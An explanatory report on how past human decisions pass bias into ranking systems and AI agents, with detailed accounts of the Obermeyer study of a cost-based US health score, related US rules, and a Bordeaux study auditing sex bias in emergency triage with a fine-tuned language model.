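# AI Agents in Healthcare Triage, Legal Review, Financial Trading and Infrastructure Management: Inherited Bias, Accountability and Power

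## How past decisions enter a system that ranks cases

A ranking system is any procedure that puts people, documents, trades or repairs in order of priority. Some are simple, such as a points score that a nurse adds up by hand, and others are machine-learning models with billions of parameters. Hospitals, law firms, banks and utilities use them because they have more cases than they have time to handle. Most draw on historical decision data, which are records of what people decided in past cases. Developers use these records to train, instruct or test a system, and the errors and omissions of earlier decision-makers can pass into the new ranking along with their good judgement.

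A system that ranks cases first gives each one a score, often an estimated probability, such as a 12 per cent chance that a patient will need intensive care within a day. It then sorts the cases by score. Somebody sets a cut-off, which may depend on the harm of missing a case or on how many beds, lawyers or repair crews are available. Cases above the cut-off lead to an action, such as a doctor seeing the patient or a lawyer reading the document. The cut-off matters as much as the score. If a clinic can call back 30 people a day, a small scoring error near thirtieth place can change who gets a call, but the same error at the bottom of the list does not.

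An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can act as well as advise, for instance by placing an order or booking an appointment. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026), a short review of the medical literature, distinguishes agents from older decision-support software by their ability to plan towards a goal, use tools and adapt their actions to intermediate results. It treats human oversight as a safeguard for clinical use rather than one of the agent's abilities. When a system only ranks cases, a person who reads the list may notice that the order looks odd. An agent can go on to book appointments from the list, and it may have acted on several hundred cases before anyone looks.

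### What each sector ranks

In healthcare, the queue may be patients in an emergency department, callers to an advice line or referrals to a specialist. Many hospitals already run predictive scores inside their electronic records, and agents have begun to answer the telephone. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a voice agent will answer calls at all eight of the institute's sites in North Carolina. In a pilot, the proportion of callers who went straight through to a triage nurse fell by nearly two-thirds. That figure measures relief for nurses, but not how quickly callers with dangerous symptoms reached one. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London is at an earlier stage and has launched a programme to investigate how agents could fit safely into hospital work (ICT&health, *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI*, 2026).

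Research on patients lags behind this. Ardic found mostly technical validation studies, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective testing in routine care. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage and pooled four that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adult emergency patients. Given one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, the models scored the patient who deteriorated higher about 87 times in 100. Under a set of assumptions, the review projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. It concluded that sorting patients well in this sense does not establish that they fare better.

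During discovery in a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant material that it holds, and lawyers use software to rank what may be millions of emails by how likely each is to matter. Lawyers have quickly adopted generative AI, the kind of model that writes text. Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), a survey of 300 US in-house legal professionals by a company that sells document-review software, found that 86 per cent of teams use it for legal work, up from 52 per cent in 2025 and 23 per cent in 2024. Figures for law firms are lower, but they answer a stricter question. Blake's *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (2026) reports that 28 per cent of US firms with 20 or more lawyers say they have fully implemented such tools across several practice areas, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. These figures cover generative AI in general, so they set only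 a loose upper limit on the use of agents, but PYMNTS's *Legal Departments Move From Testing AI to Governing It* (2026) describes agents that already review contracts and handle discovery.

In financial trading, a program ranks possible trades by expected profit after costs. Trading programs have placed orders for decades without a person approving each one, so an agent built on a language model joins a market that already has many automated participants. Firms keep their methods secret, and there are few public figures on how many let such agents trade. Past decisions also enter the system differently than they do in a hospital, because exchanges record prices whether or not a given firm traded. A trading model can therefore learn, at least roughly, from trades its owner never made. A lender can't learn this way from applicants it refused, because nobody can record how they would have repaid.

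Infrastructure managers rank pipes, bridges, substations and servers for inspection or repair because they cannot check every street or alarm. Automatic controls have long handled routine jobs such as restarting a failed server or cutting off a faulty line. An AI agent can also diagnose an unfamiliar fault and try a remedy. This work is safer to delegate when operators know how to undo the agent's mistakes. Here too, few public figures show how widely agents are used. Infrastructure records are also lopsided, because a utility knows most about the pipes that burst and the streets whose residents complained.

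### Routes from the record into the ranking

Developers train a system to predict a recorded quantity, which they call the label. A label may be an expert's reading of an X-ray, a laboratory measurement of a protein that the heart releases when damaged, or an analyst's estimate of need for care based on the cost of that care. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, warns that all of these can be biased.

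Past decisions enter a ranking system most directly when they serve as the labels it is trained on. If the label is the urgency level that a nurse chose, the model learns to predict what a nurse would choose. If the nurses rated chest pain in women as less urgent than the same pain in men, a model that predicts their ratings accurately will do the same.

A proxy label stands in for what the developer wants to know. The best-known example is cost, which a widely used US health score used to rank patients. If two people are equally ill but one lives two hours from a clinic and seldom goes, that person has lower bills. The model can predict those bills accurately and still underestimate the person's need for care.

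Some labels record what happened after a decision. These raise the problem of selective labels, in which the outcome is recorded only for cases that past decision-makers chose to examine or treat. Bail is the standard example. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can learn whether that person would have returned to court or committed another offence. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that bail risk scores are meant to predict exactly these outcomes. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of the problem in fields including medical testing, credit repayment, financial auditing and urban planning.

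Decisions can also change the outcomes that are later recorded. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which sets out a framework for proxy labels, calls these intervention effects. Each case shows only what followed the decision that was made. If nurses rush a patient to treatment and the patient recovers because of it, the record shows a good outcome. A model trained on recovery alone may then rank the next such patient low. The same paper finds selective labels hardest to deal with when features of the case, recorded or not, influenced the original selection. For example, a doctor may order a test because a patient is sweating, but the sweating is seldom recorded.

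Past decisions can influence a language model's rankings without any training on local records. A user can put past cases into the prompt, the text that instructs the model, either as worked examples or by having software look up similar cases and paste them in. A law firm might give a model twenty emails that its lawyers marked relevant and twenty that they marked irrelevant, then have it sort the rest. If those lawyers tended to pass over messages in Spanish, the examples can lead the model to do the same. Inspecting the model's parameters would not reveal this bias, because the examples don't change them.

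Past judgements also enter through the wording of records. If a nurse writes that a patient "claims" to be in pain, where a colleague would have written "reports", the note conveys doubt, and a model that takes the notes as input may lower the patient's score because of the verb. This can happen even if the model never trained on that hospital's data, since language models learn associations with such words from the general text used in their initial training.

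A feedback loop arises when a system's decisions shape the data from which it, or its successor, later learns. Suppose a water company sends crews to the streets with the highest predicted risk of leaks, and the crews record the leaks they find. Low-ranked streets get no visits and produce no reports, so the next model, trained on the updated records, ranks them lower still. An agent can speed this up because it makes and logs decisions without waiting for a person. Decisions can also feed the loop by changing people's circumstances. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) takes up the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson's argument that giving opportunities to those most likely to succeed predictably reproduces and deepens existing inequality, because people who already have advantages are more likely to succeed. On that argument, even accurate predictions can feed the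 loop.

### One hundred patients who went home untested

An invented example shows how selective labels affect a test of a new system. A hospital sees 200 patients with chest pain. Doctors test 100 of them and find a blocked artery in 20. The other 100 go home untested, and 8 of them also have a blocked artery. Nobody at the hospital knows about those 8, and its database lists all 100 untested patients as having no diagnosis.

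The hospital now compares two systems that each pick 100 patients for testing. The first copies the doctors and picks the same 100 people they tested. The second picks 90 of those 100, including 19 of the 20 known cases. It also picks 10 patients who went home, 5 of whom are ill.

| | System that copies the doctors | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses found, according to the database | 20 of 20 (100%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
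| Illnesses found in reality | 20 of 28 (71%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

The database ranks the worse system first and counts as false alarms the 5 extra patients the second system caught. Leaving untested patients out of the comparison does not fix this, because it leaves out those 5 too. The hospital can conclude only that the second system finds between 19 and 29 cases, because anywhere from none to all of the 10 disputed patients could be ill. The second system might be slightly worse than the doctors or far better.

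D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem in small-scale lending. Where the AI system was stricter than the loan officers, repayment records showed who had been right. Where it would have approved someone whom the officers refused, there was no loan and nothing to check. Commenting on methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues, D'Amour gives the size of the resulting uncertainty. Count the harm of a loan that defaults as 1, and the harm of refusing someone who would have repaid as ℓ. The difference in average error cost between the officers and the system then lies in a range of width

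(1 + ℓ) × Pr(officers refuse and the system approves).

If a disputed applicant would default, the system makes an error worth 1 that the officers avoided, and if the applicant would repay, the officers made an error worth ℓ. When ℓ is 0.5 and 5 per cent of applicants are disputed, the range is 0.075 wide, and adding more old loans of the same kind to the test does not narrow it.

In a randomised trial, chance determines which decisions come with AI advice. The lender can then estimate whether the advice improves its officers' decisions without having to settle for a range of possible answers, provided that a loan's outcome depends on the decision and not on who or what made it. For an AI system that decides by itself, the lender still gets only a range, though a narrower one than it would get by comparing the system with only the advised or only the unadvised decisions. Human decisions are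 therefore least useful for testing an agent that acts without a person.

Expert judgement can partly substitute for missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which studies forecasts of neurological recovery, applies ordinary accuracy measures only to patients whose outcome is certain. For patients whose treatment hid the outcome, it uses experts' estimates of what would otherwise have happened. The paper treats these estimates as imperfect, and they reintroduce the kind of human judgement that made the record selective in the first place.

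### Bias, gaps and measured accuracy

In this field, bias means a systematic error against a group. A gap is a set of cases missing from the record. If nurses rate every patient but rate one group's symptoms too low, the record is complete but biased. The chest-pain database has a gap, and it may also have a bias, depending on who the 8 missed patients are. Suppose the 200 patients are 100 women and 100 men, and 14 of each have the illness. If the missed patients are 4 women and 4 men, the gap affects both sexes equally. If they are 7 women and 1 man, the database will show 13 ill men and 7 ill women, and a model trained on it will learn that men with chest pain are almost twice as likely to be ill as women with chest pain.

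Nothing in the database marks that difference as false. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone cannot reveal biased labels, because a difference between groups may come from the labelling or may be real. Measuring accuracy against past decisions doesn't reveal either fault. A model that copies biased nurses exactly gets a perfect score, and a test built from the same record leaves out the same cases. Detecting these faults requires other evidence. The paper suggests consulting domain experts, running dedicated experiments, or checking the label against other health outcomes. For example, a hospital could test a small random sample of the patients it would normally send home.

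Another check is the paired test, in which an evaluator gives a system two records that differ in one detail, such as the patient's sex, and checks whether the decision changes. The test isolates the effect of that detail well, and it is easy to run because it needs no outcome data. But a model may infer the patient's sex from parts of the record that the evaluator didn't change, and the test leaves out patients who have no records.

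### Accountability and concentrated deployment

Accountability means that someone can be made to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. With a ranking system, that could be any of several parties. A provider builds the system, a deployer such as a hospital or law firm uses it on real cases, and the people whose past decisions supplied the labels may have left years ago. How the law divides liability among them differs by sector. Internal rules also vary. In the survey that Blake reports, 95 per cent of law firms with 150 or more lawyers had clear policies for using AI in client matters, compared with 26 per cent of solo practitioners.

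Concentrated deployment means that many decisions or institutions depend on one system or a few suppliers. Its extreme form is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm or ones that share components. Jain and colleagues, following the legal theorist Joseph Fishkin, consider a decision point more restrictive when it affects more people and opportunities and controls access more strictly. A nurse who underrates one kind of chest pain affects the patients on that nurse's shifts, and a patient who goes to another hospital may see a nurse who rates the pain correctly. If both hospitals use the same model, the patient's pain can be underrated at both.

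## A US health score that ranked patients by cost

Most US health systems run care-management programmes for patients with complex illnesses. Patients in them get a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems buy software that scores every patient to show who should come first. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used scores and found that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. The score predicted what a patient's care would cost, and was about equally accurate for both groups.

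An ideal ranking would order patients by how much the programme would help them. To estimate that, a developer would need to know how each patient would fare both in the programme and outside it, but a patient's record can show only one of these outcomes. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest need benefit most. The manufacturer of this score used the next year's medical spending as a proxy label for need.

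### The score and its two cut-offs

The researchers obtained records from a large academic hospital for primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All had insurance, 71 per cent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many patients appear in more than one year, so the data cover about 100,000 patient-years, 12 per cent of them for Black patients.

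Each year the software used a patient's insurance claims from the year before to predict the patient's total medical spending in the current year. The data included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The software did not use race. The hospital ranked patients by predicted spending, and those above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration by the programme. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctors, who received extra information from the patients' records and considered whether the programme would help.

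### Equal costs, unequal illness

There are many ways to test a score for bias, and no score can satisfy all of them at once. Obermeyer and colleagues chose calibration because it was close to how the hospital used the score. A score is calibrated across two groups if patients with the same score turn out alike on average, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B].

Here R is the score, W and B stand for White and Black patients, Y is the quantity of interest and E means the average. The result depends on the choice of Y.

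The score roughly passes if Y is cost but fails if Y is illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Their average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a gap that earlier research links to a 30 per cent difference in mortality.

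The two results fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. The system spent less on surgery and specialists for them, but more on emergency visits and dialysis.

Lack of insurance can't explain the gap, since everyone in the sample was insured. The paper suggests other causes but doesn't settle how much each contributes. Poorer patients may lack transport or time off work, doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may have less trust in the health system. The paper cites a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes the score's fault as a measurement problem, because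 past costs reflect a patient's access to care as well as the need for it.

A score can predict cost accurately and still rank equally ill patients differently. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. The first lives near a clinic, sees specialists regularly and costs the insurer $5,000 a year for each condition, or $20,000 in all. The second can rarely leave work for an appointment and costs $4,000 for each condition, or $16,000. A model that predicts both bills perfectly ranks the first patient higher. If everyone above $18,000 gets a place, the second patient misses out despite being just as ill.

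Now suppose that the second patient develops a fifth condition, which raises the second bill to $20,000 and gives the two patients the same score. The score passes the test on cost because both bills are $20,000, but it fails on illness because the first patient has four conditions and the second has five. More data would not help, because the cost predictions are already perfect. In general, if a group's spending per condition is c, a patient with predicted cost R has R/c conditions, so two groups with different values of c will differ in illness at every score.

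Comparing selection rates could have been misleading. Black patients accounted for 12 per cent of patient-years but 17.7 per cent of those above the 97th percentile, which might look like favourable treatment. They were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients, and their scores were not as high as that difference warranted. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) makes the general point that an algorithm can satisfy fairness criteria for groups and still predict the wrong quantity, and proposes a separate check for that fault.

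### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to estimate how many places were at stake. They compared White patients just above a cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped the two when the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the correction raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

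The 46.5 per cent figure became the study's best-known result, but it is not a forecast of which patients a better score would select. The simulation used illness recorded in the year the score was meant to predict, which no model can know in advance. It also made swaps in only one direction, never replacing a healthier patient with a sicker White patient from further down the list.

In a second experiment, which was closer to what a developer could do, the researchers used the hospital's data to build three new models. Each was trained to predict a different label, and none used race as an input. The researchers trained the models on a random two-thirds of the sample and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

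| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The new top group accounted for less of the total spending and more of the illness, so the switch would make it harder for a health system to find expensive patients, if that is its main aim. But the programme works mostly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and the two top groups accounted for almost equal shares of the costs of those crises, 18.7 per cent with the cost label and 18.2 per cent with the chronic-conditions label. Developers of emergency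 triage models face a similar choice of label when they train on recorded outcomes.

The hospital's doctors did little to correct the ranking. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores, at the actual enrolment rates, would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.83 in the paper's own test). If the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score, the share would have been 26.9 per cent. The doctors had the patients' records, so they had at least some of the information needed for a better choice. Enrolment also depended on other factors, such as which practice a patient attended, and the study could not separate these from the doctors' judgement.

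The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which the paper does not name, after they had finished the analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, because almost nothing else changed. The two teams planned to include the improvement in a future version of the product, with the researchers working unpaid. The paper ends with that plan, so it doesn't show whether hospitals ever received a corrected score.

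### Why outsiders can seldom run such an audit

Companies usually keep their algorithms secret. Outside researchers can sometimes submit test cases and compare the results, but without the training data and the label, they can only guess why a disparity arises. Submitting pairs of cases that differed only in race would not have revealed the disparity here, because the software did not take race as an input.

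Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs and scores, knew what it predicted, and could link each patient to later bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. The laboratory results mattered most, because a manufacturer that holds only insurance claims can confirm that its score predicts cost but may have no such results to check patients' health. Buyers were also poorly placed to notice the problem, since the industry judged these products by how well they predicted cost. A Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, measured accuracy the same way.

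Privacy law also kept the researchers from publishing the patients' records, so they released their code and a synthetic dataset that imitates the statistical patterns of the real one. Other researchers have used this dataset to test methods for dealing with proxy labels. These tests can show how a method behaves, but they can't independently confirm what happened at the hospital.

### Whether a count of conditions measures need

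The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A simple count gives mild arthritis the same weight as kidney failure, and it includes only diagnosed conditions. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization*, a study of Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), explains that Black enrollees use fewer services and so have fewer documented conditions than White enrollees with the same underlying health. If that also held at the hospital, the true gap in illness was wider than 4.8 against 3.8, and a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate how ill some Black patients are. The laboratory results partly address this problem because they measure severity directly, but the hospital has them only for patients who had the tests.

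The programme may also have altered the costs that the score was meant to predict. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) re-analysed the published data and found that the error rates of cost as a measure of illness differed between patients inside and outside the programme. Closer supervision could explain this, since a nurse who finds untreated problems sends the patient for more care, which raises costs. But the hospital did not enrol patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the data don't show. If enrolment does raise costs, a model later trained on those costs could score enrolled patients higher because they were enrolled, creating a feedback loop. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of the programme on their measures of health.

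A more basic objection is that the neediest patients may not be the ones who benefit most. A patient with seven conditions may be too ill for extra appointments to change much, while one with three might avoid a hospital stay. The paper acknowledges that health systems only assume that the neediest patients gain most, but its new labels still depend on that assumption. They make the score a better measure of illness, but only a trial or a similar comparison could show which patients the programme helps.

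Other papers cover what a developer can do when cost is the only label available. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) finds that adjusting a cost model until its predictions are fair still leaves unfairness in other measures of health. It gets better results by treating cost and several health measures as imperfect signs of one underlying state. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) finds that leaving out some inputs can make a cost-trained model both more accurate about illness and more equitable. In the invented example, a record of missed appointments would help a model predict the second patient's low bills. Without that record, the model would overestimate the bills, and its score would come closer to the patient's real need.

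### US rules since the study

In May 2024 the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) forbids hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". These range from paper flowcharts to AI, and include tools that insurers use to approve or refuse care. The office cites the Obermeyer study in its discussion of tools that health systems apply to whole groups of patients.

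Besides the ban, the rule creates two duties. An organisation must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. These duties are poorly suited to the racial bias in the cost score. The score used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it, but none of its inputs measured race. The office chose not to make hospitals search for inputs that measure race indirectly, because there are so many. A hospital could therefore have justified the use of age on medical grounds without comparing how ill its Black and White patients were.

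The general ban still applies to indirect discrimination, and a hospital that has reason to suspect a tool must look for public information or ask the developer. The office says a hospital might learn of a risk from sources such as journal articles and news reports. Hospitals had objected that they don't build these tools and can't audit them all. In response, the office said it would consider an organisation's size and resources, what the developer had disclosed and whether the organisation had a process for evaluating tools.

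The rule's main example of a remedy concerns a bias that is easier to find. A standard equation for kidney function included an adjustment for race, so Black patients needed more advanced kidney failure to qualify for the same care. A hospital can comply by switching to a revised equation without the adjustment. The cost score could not be corrected this way because it did not include race. The national organ transplant network had already approved a change in December 2022 to the waiting times of kidney candidates affected by the old calculation.

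Hospitals had to comply with the two duties by 1 May 2025. By then, changed priorities and a reorganisation at HHS had made enforcement uncertain, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. In October 2025 a federal court struck down only the parts of the rule on gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against race discrimination.

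Meanwhile, hospitals are losing a source of information the rule relied on. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), also part of HHS, sets the criteria for certifying health-record software. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to let users see 31 facts about it. These included the tool's intended use, training data, known risks and performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Such a list, known as a model card, could have prompted a hospital to ask why a score meant to find sick patients had been trained on spending data.

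ONC later proposed to drop the model card. According to the law firm Reed Smith, its reasons were that the card had not been shown to be clinically useful and that White House policy was to deregulate AI. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still eliminates the model card, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). A hospital can still ask a vendor what its score predicts, but the 2024 civil rights rule imposes duties on the organisation that uses a tool and does not require an outside vendor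 to answer.

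## Emergency triage models trained on nurses' decisions or on outcomes

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a triage nurse asks a few questions, measures vital signs and assigns a level of urgency, usually from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (can wait). That level largely determines how soon a doctor sees the patient. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, which can delay treatment needed within minutes. Over-triage, the opposite error, takes staff away from other patients, although many departments accept some of it as a safety margin.

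A developer training a model to suggest a triage level must choose a label, as the makers of the cost-based health score did. The label can be the level that nurses gave in the past, which carries over their mistakes, or what later happened to the patient, such as a transfer to intensive care. A hospital can also skip this training and give the case to a general-purpose language model.

All of these models are hard to judge. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) points out that no gold standard exists for deciding whether a nurse rated a given patient correctly. Later outcomes provide some evidence, but the nurse didn't know them at the time. Still, there are signs that nurses' errors affect some groups of patients more than others. The same paper cites research in which women with acute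 coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, received less urgent triage levels than men. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a matched comparison in which African American patients received less urgent levels than White patients and waited longer.

### A model that imitates nurses in Bordeaux

The Bordeaux team built its model of nurses' decisions to study the nurses, not for use in an emergency department. A nurse cannot be shown the same patient once as a man and once as a woman, but a model trained to predict nurses' ratings can rate both versions.

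The team started with 520,621 admissions to the adult emergency department of Bordeaux University Hospital between 2013 and 2021. They kept records from 2016 onwards, after a five-level scale came into use, and discarded those with missing data. They also left out conditions tied to one sex, such as pregnancy, and patients at level 1, whom staff often take straight to resuscitation without recording a level. That left 144,888 visits.

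They fine-tuned (further trained) Mistral NeMo, a language model with 12 billion parameters, on half of these visits to output the level that the nurse had chosen. Each example contained the patient's vital signs, complaint, medical history and triage notes, along with the nurse's sex and years of experience. A second language model changed the patient's sex in the other half of the records, both in the data field and in the text, under instructions to change nothing else. Two reviewers, one of them an emergency doctor, checked 500 rewritten records and classed none as a failure.

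The model's agreement with the nurses was 0.718 on a measure called quadratically weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O(i, j) / Σ (i − j)² E(i, j).

Here O(i, j) is the share of patients to whom the nurse gave level i and the model gave level j. E(i, j) is the share expected by chance if the nurse and model used each level as often as they do but rated independently. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the difference between levels is squared, a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Published comparisons between human raters range from 0.61 to 0.81, so the model agreed with the nurses about as well as trained people agree with each other. It came within one level of the nurse for 98.9 per cent of patients. Like any test against past decisions, this does not show that the ratings were right.

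Swapping the patient's sex changed the triage level the model assigned in 8.4 per cent of cases, but most of these changes cancelled out. Of the men relabelled as women, 4.9 per cent received a less urgent level and 3.6 per cent a more urgent one. Of the women relabelled as men, 4.6 per cent received a more urgent level and 3.8 per cent a less urgent one. Across both groups, the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely to get the less urgent level (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3), and the two versions differed by about a hundredth of a level on average. The effect was largest among patients of intermediate urgency.

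Guerra-Adames and colleagues multiply this rate by the roughly 10 million emergency visits that women in France make each year, which gives about 110,000 extra low ratings. They advise giving this number little weight. It rests on the assumption that a shift in a model's output equals a shift in care, and it is not a count of harmed patients.

The team repeated the test on 76,432 admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, using the anonymised MIMIC-IV dataset. The shift again went against women and was larger, at 2.2 points, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. The American text came from discharge notes, which doctors write after treatment, although the team tried to screen out material that a triage nurse wouldn't have had. The American scale also reflects how many tests and treatments a patient will probably need, so a lower level does not always mean a longer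 safe wait. The swap changed 28.2 per cent of the levels, which suggests a much less stable model. The team presents the Boston result as a sign that the method works elsewhere, not as a clinical replication.

Some evidence suggests that the shift comes from the Bordeaux records and not from the model's earlier training on general text. A smaller model trained only on the hospital's data showed a similar pattern, though it was weaker on one of two measures. The shift also appeared in cases that female nurses had rated but was close to zero for male nurses, and random error in a model would be unlikely to vary with the nurse's sex. An earlier paper by the same team, *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), tested four fine-tuned models and likewise found a stronger effect with female nurses. The effect was also larger when patients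 reported more pain and smaller when nurses had more experience.

Other results are harder to explain. When the team deleted the sex field and changed only the wording of the notes, both swaps moved the model towards more urgent levels, by a net 10.3 points when the wording changed from male to female and 12.3 points when it changed from female to male. A preference for one sex would move the two swaps in opposite directions, so the model may have been reacting to the rewriting itself. These movements are about ten times the size of the 1.1-point shift, which appeared only when the team changed the field and the wording together. The team also trained the model only once, so it is unknown how much the result would vary between training runs.

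The team then trained a new model on the Boston data with the patient's sex removed from both the field and the text. The gap between the average levels predicted for men and women fell from 0.033 to 0.0005, and agreement with the nurses rose slightly, from 0.603 to 0.627. Apparently the model had relied on explicit statements of sex and could not use other details to replace them. The team did not repeat this step in Bordeaux.

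A hospital could use the same step to repair a triage model, but that would not correct the nurses' labels. If nurses underrate a kind of chest pain that mostly women report, a model trained on their ratings would learn to underrate it too, in women and in the few men who have it, even if the model was never given the patient's sex. A paired test would not detect this, because both versions of the record would get the same low rating.

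Guerra-Adames and colleagues describe their work as a feasibility study of documents, which cannot establish how nurses behave at the bedside. Nurses also see whether a patient is agitated and hear how the patient speaks, but the data included neither. The researchers propose a follow-up in which clinicians who don't know the patient's sex rate the original and the swapped notes, and researchers then compare those ratings with waiting times and outcomes.

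### Models trained on what happened to the patient

A model that predicts intensive care or death can use those outcomes as its labels instead of nurses' ratings. If nurses underrate the urgency of women's conditions, such a model can still learn from the women who later deteriorated. In their review, Ashour and El-Banna found four studies that compared AI-assisted models directly with another method on the same data, and the AI-assisted models performed better in all four. In pairs where only one patient had the outcome, they ranked that patient first about 7 to 12 more times per 100 than the other method did. Ashour and El-Banna could not combine the four results because the studies did not report the necessary statistics. They also found that few studies had tested their models at other hospitals, and their findings on equity are projections from assumptions.

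Some outcomes, such as hospital admission, are also decisions. Suppose two patients have equally severe pneumonia. The doctor admits the one who lives alone and sends the other home to a family that can watch for trouble. A model trained on admissions learns from such cases to rate people who live alone as more urgent, even when they don't need a doctor any sooner. Admission to intensive care is a closer measure of illness, but it depends on free beds, and prompt treatment can prevent it. Patients who leave the waiting room before being seen have no recorded outcome. If one group waits longer and leaves more often, the model has less data about that group, which the old system already served worse.

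TriageGO, made by the diagnostics company Beckman Coulter, is an outcome-based tool that nurses already use. It suggests a triage level, and the nurse decides. Taylor and colleagues studied its introduction at three US emergency departments, using data on 174,648 visits. According to *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Cheng, 2026), nurses with the tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. This is stronger evidence than a test on old records, because it covers what nurses did with the advice. But a department that installs new software may also retrain its staff or change its routines, and only a randomised comparison could separate these effects. Faster and more accurate triage should help patients, though neither result measures survival.

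Triage could also become more accurate overall without improving for every group of patients. If a tool helped nurses identify more critically ill men but no more critically ill women, average accuracy would rise while the gap between men and women widened. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), a separate three-page paper on the tool's introduction at several sites, addresses this question and presents the tool as a way to make triage fairer.

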